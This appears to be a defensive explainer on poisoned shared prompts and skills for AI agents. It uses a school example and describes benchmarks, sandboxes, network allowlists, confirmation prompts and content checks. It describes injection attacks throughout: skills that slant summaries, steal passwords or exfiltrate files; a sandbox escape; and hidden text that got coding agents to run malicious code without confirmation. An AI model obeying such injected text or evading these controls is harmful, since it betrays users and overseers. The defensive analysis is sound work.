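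Models are getting better at ranking instructions. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini on conflicting instructions that another model wrote to defeat it, which raised its average score on 16 tests of this skill from 84.1% to 94.1% but made its ordinary chat answers slightly worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of automated attempts by users to override higher-priority instructions, and 99.79% of indirect injections. These are the developer's own tests, and they measure how well the model keeps a system prompt from being overridden, whether or not that prompt is malicious.

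Other models are less consistent. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations from several companies, before Astra's release. On average, models followed the system prompt over a conflicting user prompt in 84.6% of tests, and the user prompt over conflicting text from a tool in 69.6%. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that some of its eight models tended to follow the user over the system prompt, at least in conflicts about formatting and style. Such a model might resist a poisoned system prompt better, but its users could override a legitimate one just as easily.

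### Loading a stranger's prompt at a lower rank

The ranking could help if the school wrote its own short, fixed system prompt and loaded the stranger's prompt beneath it as a user message. The fixed prompt would define the task and forbid the agent to delete files, send them elsewhere or favour any company.

Under the formal rule, this blocks only instructions that conflict with the fixed prompt. If the fixed prompt doesn't mention costs, the model should follow an instruction to understate them. The school therefore has to anticipate the harm, although a general rule such as "report every cost exactly as the document states it" would cover many cases.

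The shared prompt also becomes somewhat less useful. As a user message, the tutor's rule about hints has the same rank as the pupil's demand for an answer. If the school loads it as tool output, a well-trained model should ignore the prompt's instructions unless the user asked for them. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that models learn a few fixed ranks, with no separate one for a stranger's skill. The operator may not be able to choose a skill's rank. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) explains that agent software puts only a skill's name, location and short description in the system prompt, and the agent opens the full instructions when it needs them.

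No study seems to have loaded the same poisoned prompt at two ranks and compared the harm. Schmotz and colleagues tested something similar by adding malicious lines to ordinary skills. Some of the lines were ambiguous, such as an instruction to back up files to an outside server. For these, the researchers added a rule to the system prompt that either authorised or forbade the action, so a good agent would obey in one case and refuse in the other. They report that attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time on leading models in early 2026, but that figure doesn't measure how much the rule helped.

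McCauley and colleagues measured the effect of a warning more clearly, although their hostile text came from tools rather than skills. Models resisted the hostile text in 63.4% of tests with no warning in the system prompt, 69.3% with a brief warning and 76.2% with a detailed one. The benefit varied widely between models. Grok 4.20 improved from 31.0% to 88.9%, while one Qwen 3 model stayed at about 5%.

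Resistance also depended on what the hostile text asked for, as these averages across all 32 configurations show.

| What the hostile text asked for | Tests in which models resisted |
|---|---|
| Close other support tickets | 94.0% |
| Disclose details of another ticket | 86.8% |
| Skip an action the task required | 63.9% |
| Answer in a different language | 45.9% |
| Misstate what the source said | 45.4% |

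Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every request from a tool, so the choice of model matters a lot. But on a typical model in this test, the lender instruction would have a good chance of working even at the lowest rank.

Better training may help. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) found that existing training sets lacked conflicts in which two instructions set different goals, and that adding such conflicts improved how two small open models ranked instructions. The user's wording can also help. *System Prompt Poisoning* found that detailed, step-by-step requests could weaken a poisoned system prompt, though not neutralise it. For example, the office might ask the agent to list every fee in an offer before writing the summary.

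### Limits enforced by other software

The office can also restrict the agent with ordinary software, which enforces the same limits whatever the prompt contains. It should set those limits in the program that runs the agent rather than rely on the skill to declare them. A skill can list the tools it uses, but the list is optional, and Li, Wu and colleagues warn that some agent programs enforce a declared restriction while others silently discard it.

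Summarizing a document requires very few tools. If the agent can only read the document and return text, and a separate program emails the result to the head teacher, the poisoned skill cannot delete a file or contact a stranger. It can still read anything the reading tool can open, so the office should limit that tool to the document being summarized. The office should also limit which other skills the agent can load, since *SkillGuard* (2026) notes that the model usually makes that choice.

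When a job requires the agent to use an account, the office can keep the password in a separate program that adds it to approved requests after they leave the agent. The skill then can't steal the password, but it can still misuse the account while it runs, perhaps by emailing a confidential document from the school's address. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also advise agent developers to remove anything that looks like a key from a script's output before the model reads it.

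Restricting network access to a list of approved addresses stops a skill from sending passwords to an unknown server. The list must also cover the connection to the model, because a shared prompt could redirect that connection, as AgentSmith did. The restriction can't stop a skill from sending data it shouldn't to an approved address.

*RuntimeTickets* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) tested this weakness by running malicious skills and their harmless counterparts on real agent software, with dummy servers in place of outside services. In the main test, a fixed list of approved addresses let through 75% of the attacks that agents attempted. Some of these attacks used the same address as the legitimate task, which would work for an attacker who could read what arrived there.

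Their own system checks whether the recipient, content and amount of everything the agent sends fit the task. Before the task begins, a model drafts rules that can only narrow the owner's permissions, and ordinary code enforces those rules. In tests, the system stopped every attempted attack and blocked no harmless skills. This is encouraging, but agents attempted an attack in only a minority of runs, and the researchers were testing their own design. For the school, such a check would allow one summary to go to the head teacher but block a file of passwords sent to the same address. It would presumably also allow a summary that understated the lender's costs, because the recipient, format and amount would all be correct.

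A sandbox is an isolated environment that contains only what the agent needs. If the office puts a copy of the document there, the skill can delete the copy but not the original. This works only if the skill can't escape the sandbox. Gao and colleagues cite a study by Shan and colleagues in which OpenClaw, without extra protection, resisted only 17% of escape attempts. Even a perfect sandbox doesn't protect the office from false statements in the summary, because the summary has to leave the sandbox.

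Finally, the office can require a person to confirm consequential actions, such as deleting a file or sending one outside the school. The confirmation message should come from ordinary software and show the actual recipient and attachments, since a model under the skill's influence might describe a theft as a routine backup. The skill can still succeed if the person approves without reading, so the office should keep these requests rare by saving them for actions it can't easily undo.

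### Letting a model decide what is safe

Some coding agents reduce confirmation requests by letting a model judge which commands are safe to run without asking the user. In July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, showed that this barrier is weak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that they hid misleading text in a software project and asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to review it. The agents accepted a malicious program as a routine part of the review and ran it without confirmation.

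The demonstration worked with several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It shows that the attack is possible but doesn't measure how often it would succeed. The attack works because the model judging a command relies on text the attacker can write, so the same wording can mislead it about both the task and the risk. A poisoned skill might do this more easily than a hidden comment, because the agent is already meant to take instructions from it. A model's judgement can be a useful extra check, but a fixed rule or a person should make the final decision on consequential actions.

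### False and slanted answers

With all these limits in place, the poisoned skill can no longer easily steal passwords or destroy originals. It can still write a summary for the head teacher that describes an expensive loan as cheap. The office has permitted it to write summaries, and no permission system can distinguish an honest summary from a slanted one based on files and network connections, so the office has to check the content.

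The most direct check is to compare the output with a source that the skill can't alter. For a summary, this is the original document, which the office should open outside the agent. A simple program can confirm that every price and date in the summary appears in the original. The program may miss a fee that the summary leaves out, so a person should read the original before the school signs anything. No single document covers the tutor's claims about loans, so the school would have to compare them with an independent source, such as a consumer advice service.

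The office can also run the same document through a second prompt, preferably one its own staff wrote, because another public prompt might be a copy of the first and contain the same poison. Even unpoisoned prompts can produce quite different answers, so the comparison should focus on important facts, such as the interest rate, the fees and the total repayment. If the two summaries disagree, someone has to check the document to find out which one is wrong. Running a second prompt roughly doubles the cost of the model, so the office may want to do it only for documents about money, health or law.

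A second model could make the comparison, but if the office asks it whether the summary follows the skill's instructions, it could approve a summary that understates the lender's costs, because the skill calls for that. Models are also poor judges of conflicting instructions. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that most judge models did worse than random guessing on a set of examples in which system and user prompts often conflicted. It would be better to give the judge the document and the summary, but not the skill, and ask whether the summary omits or changes any cost.

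People can also read a sample of the agent's answers, but a random sample is a slow way to find conditional poisoning. Suppose the tutor gives 40 answers an hour, around the clock, and one in a thousand is poisoned. Someone who reads a random 5% would read 48 a day and wait an average of about 21 days for the first poisoned one.

Now suppose 1% of the answers mention loans and these include all the poisoned ones. Someone who reads only the loan answers would read about 10 a day and see the first bad answer after about 25 hours on average. This assumes the reader recognises the slant and has chosen the right subject. The school should therefore read every answer on a few sensitive subjects and a small random sample of the rest.
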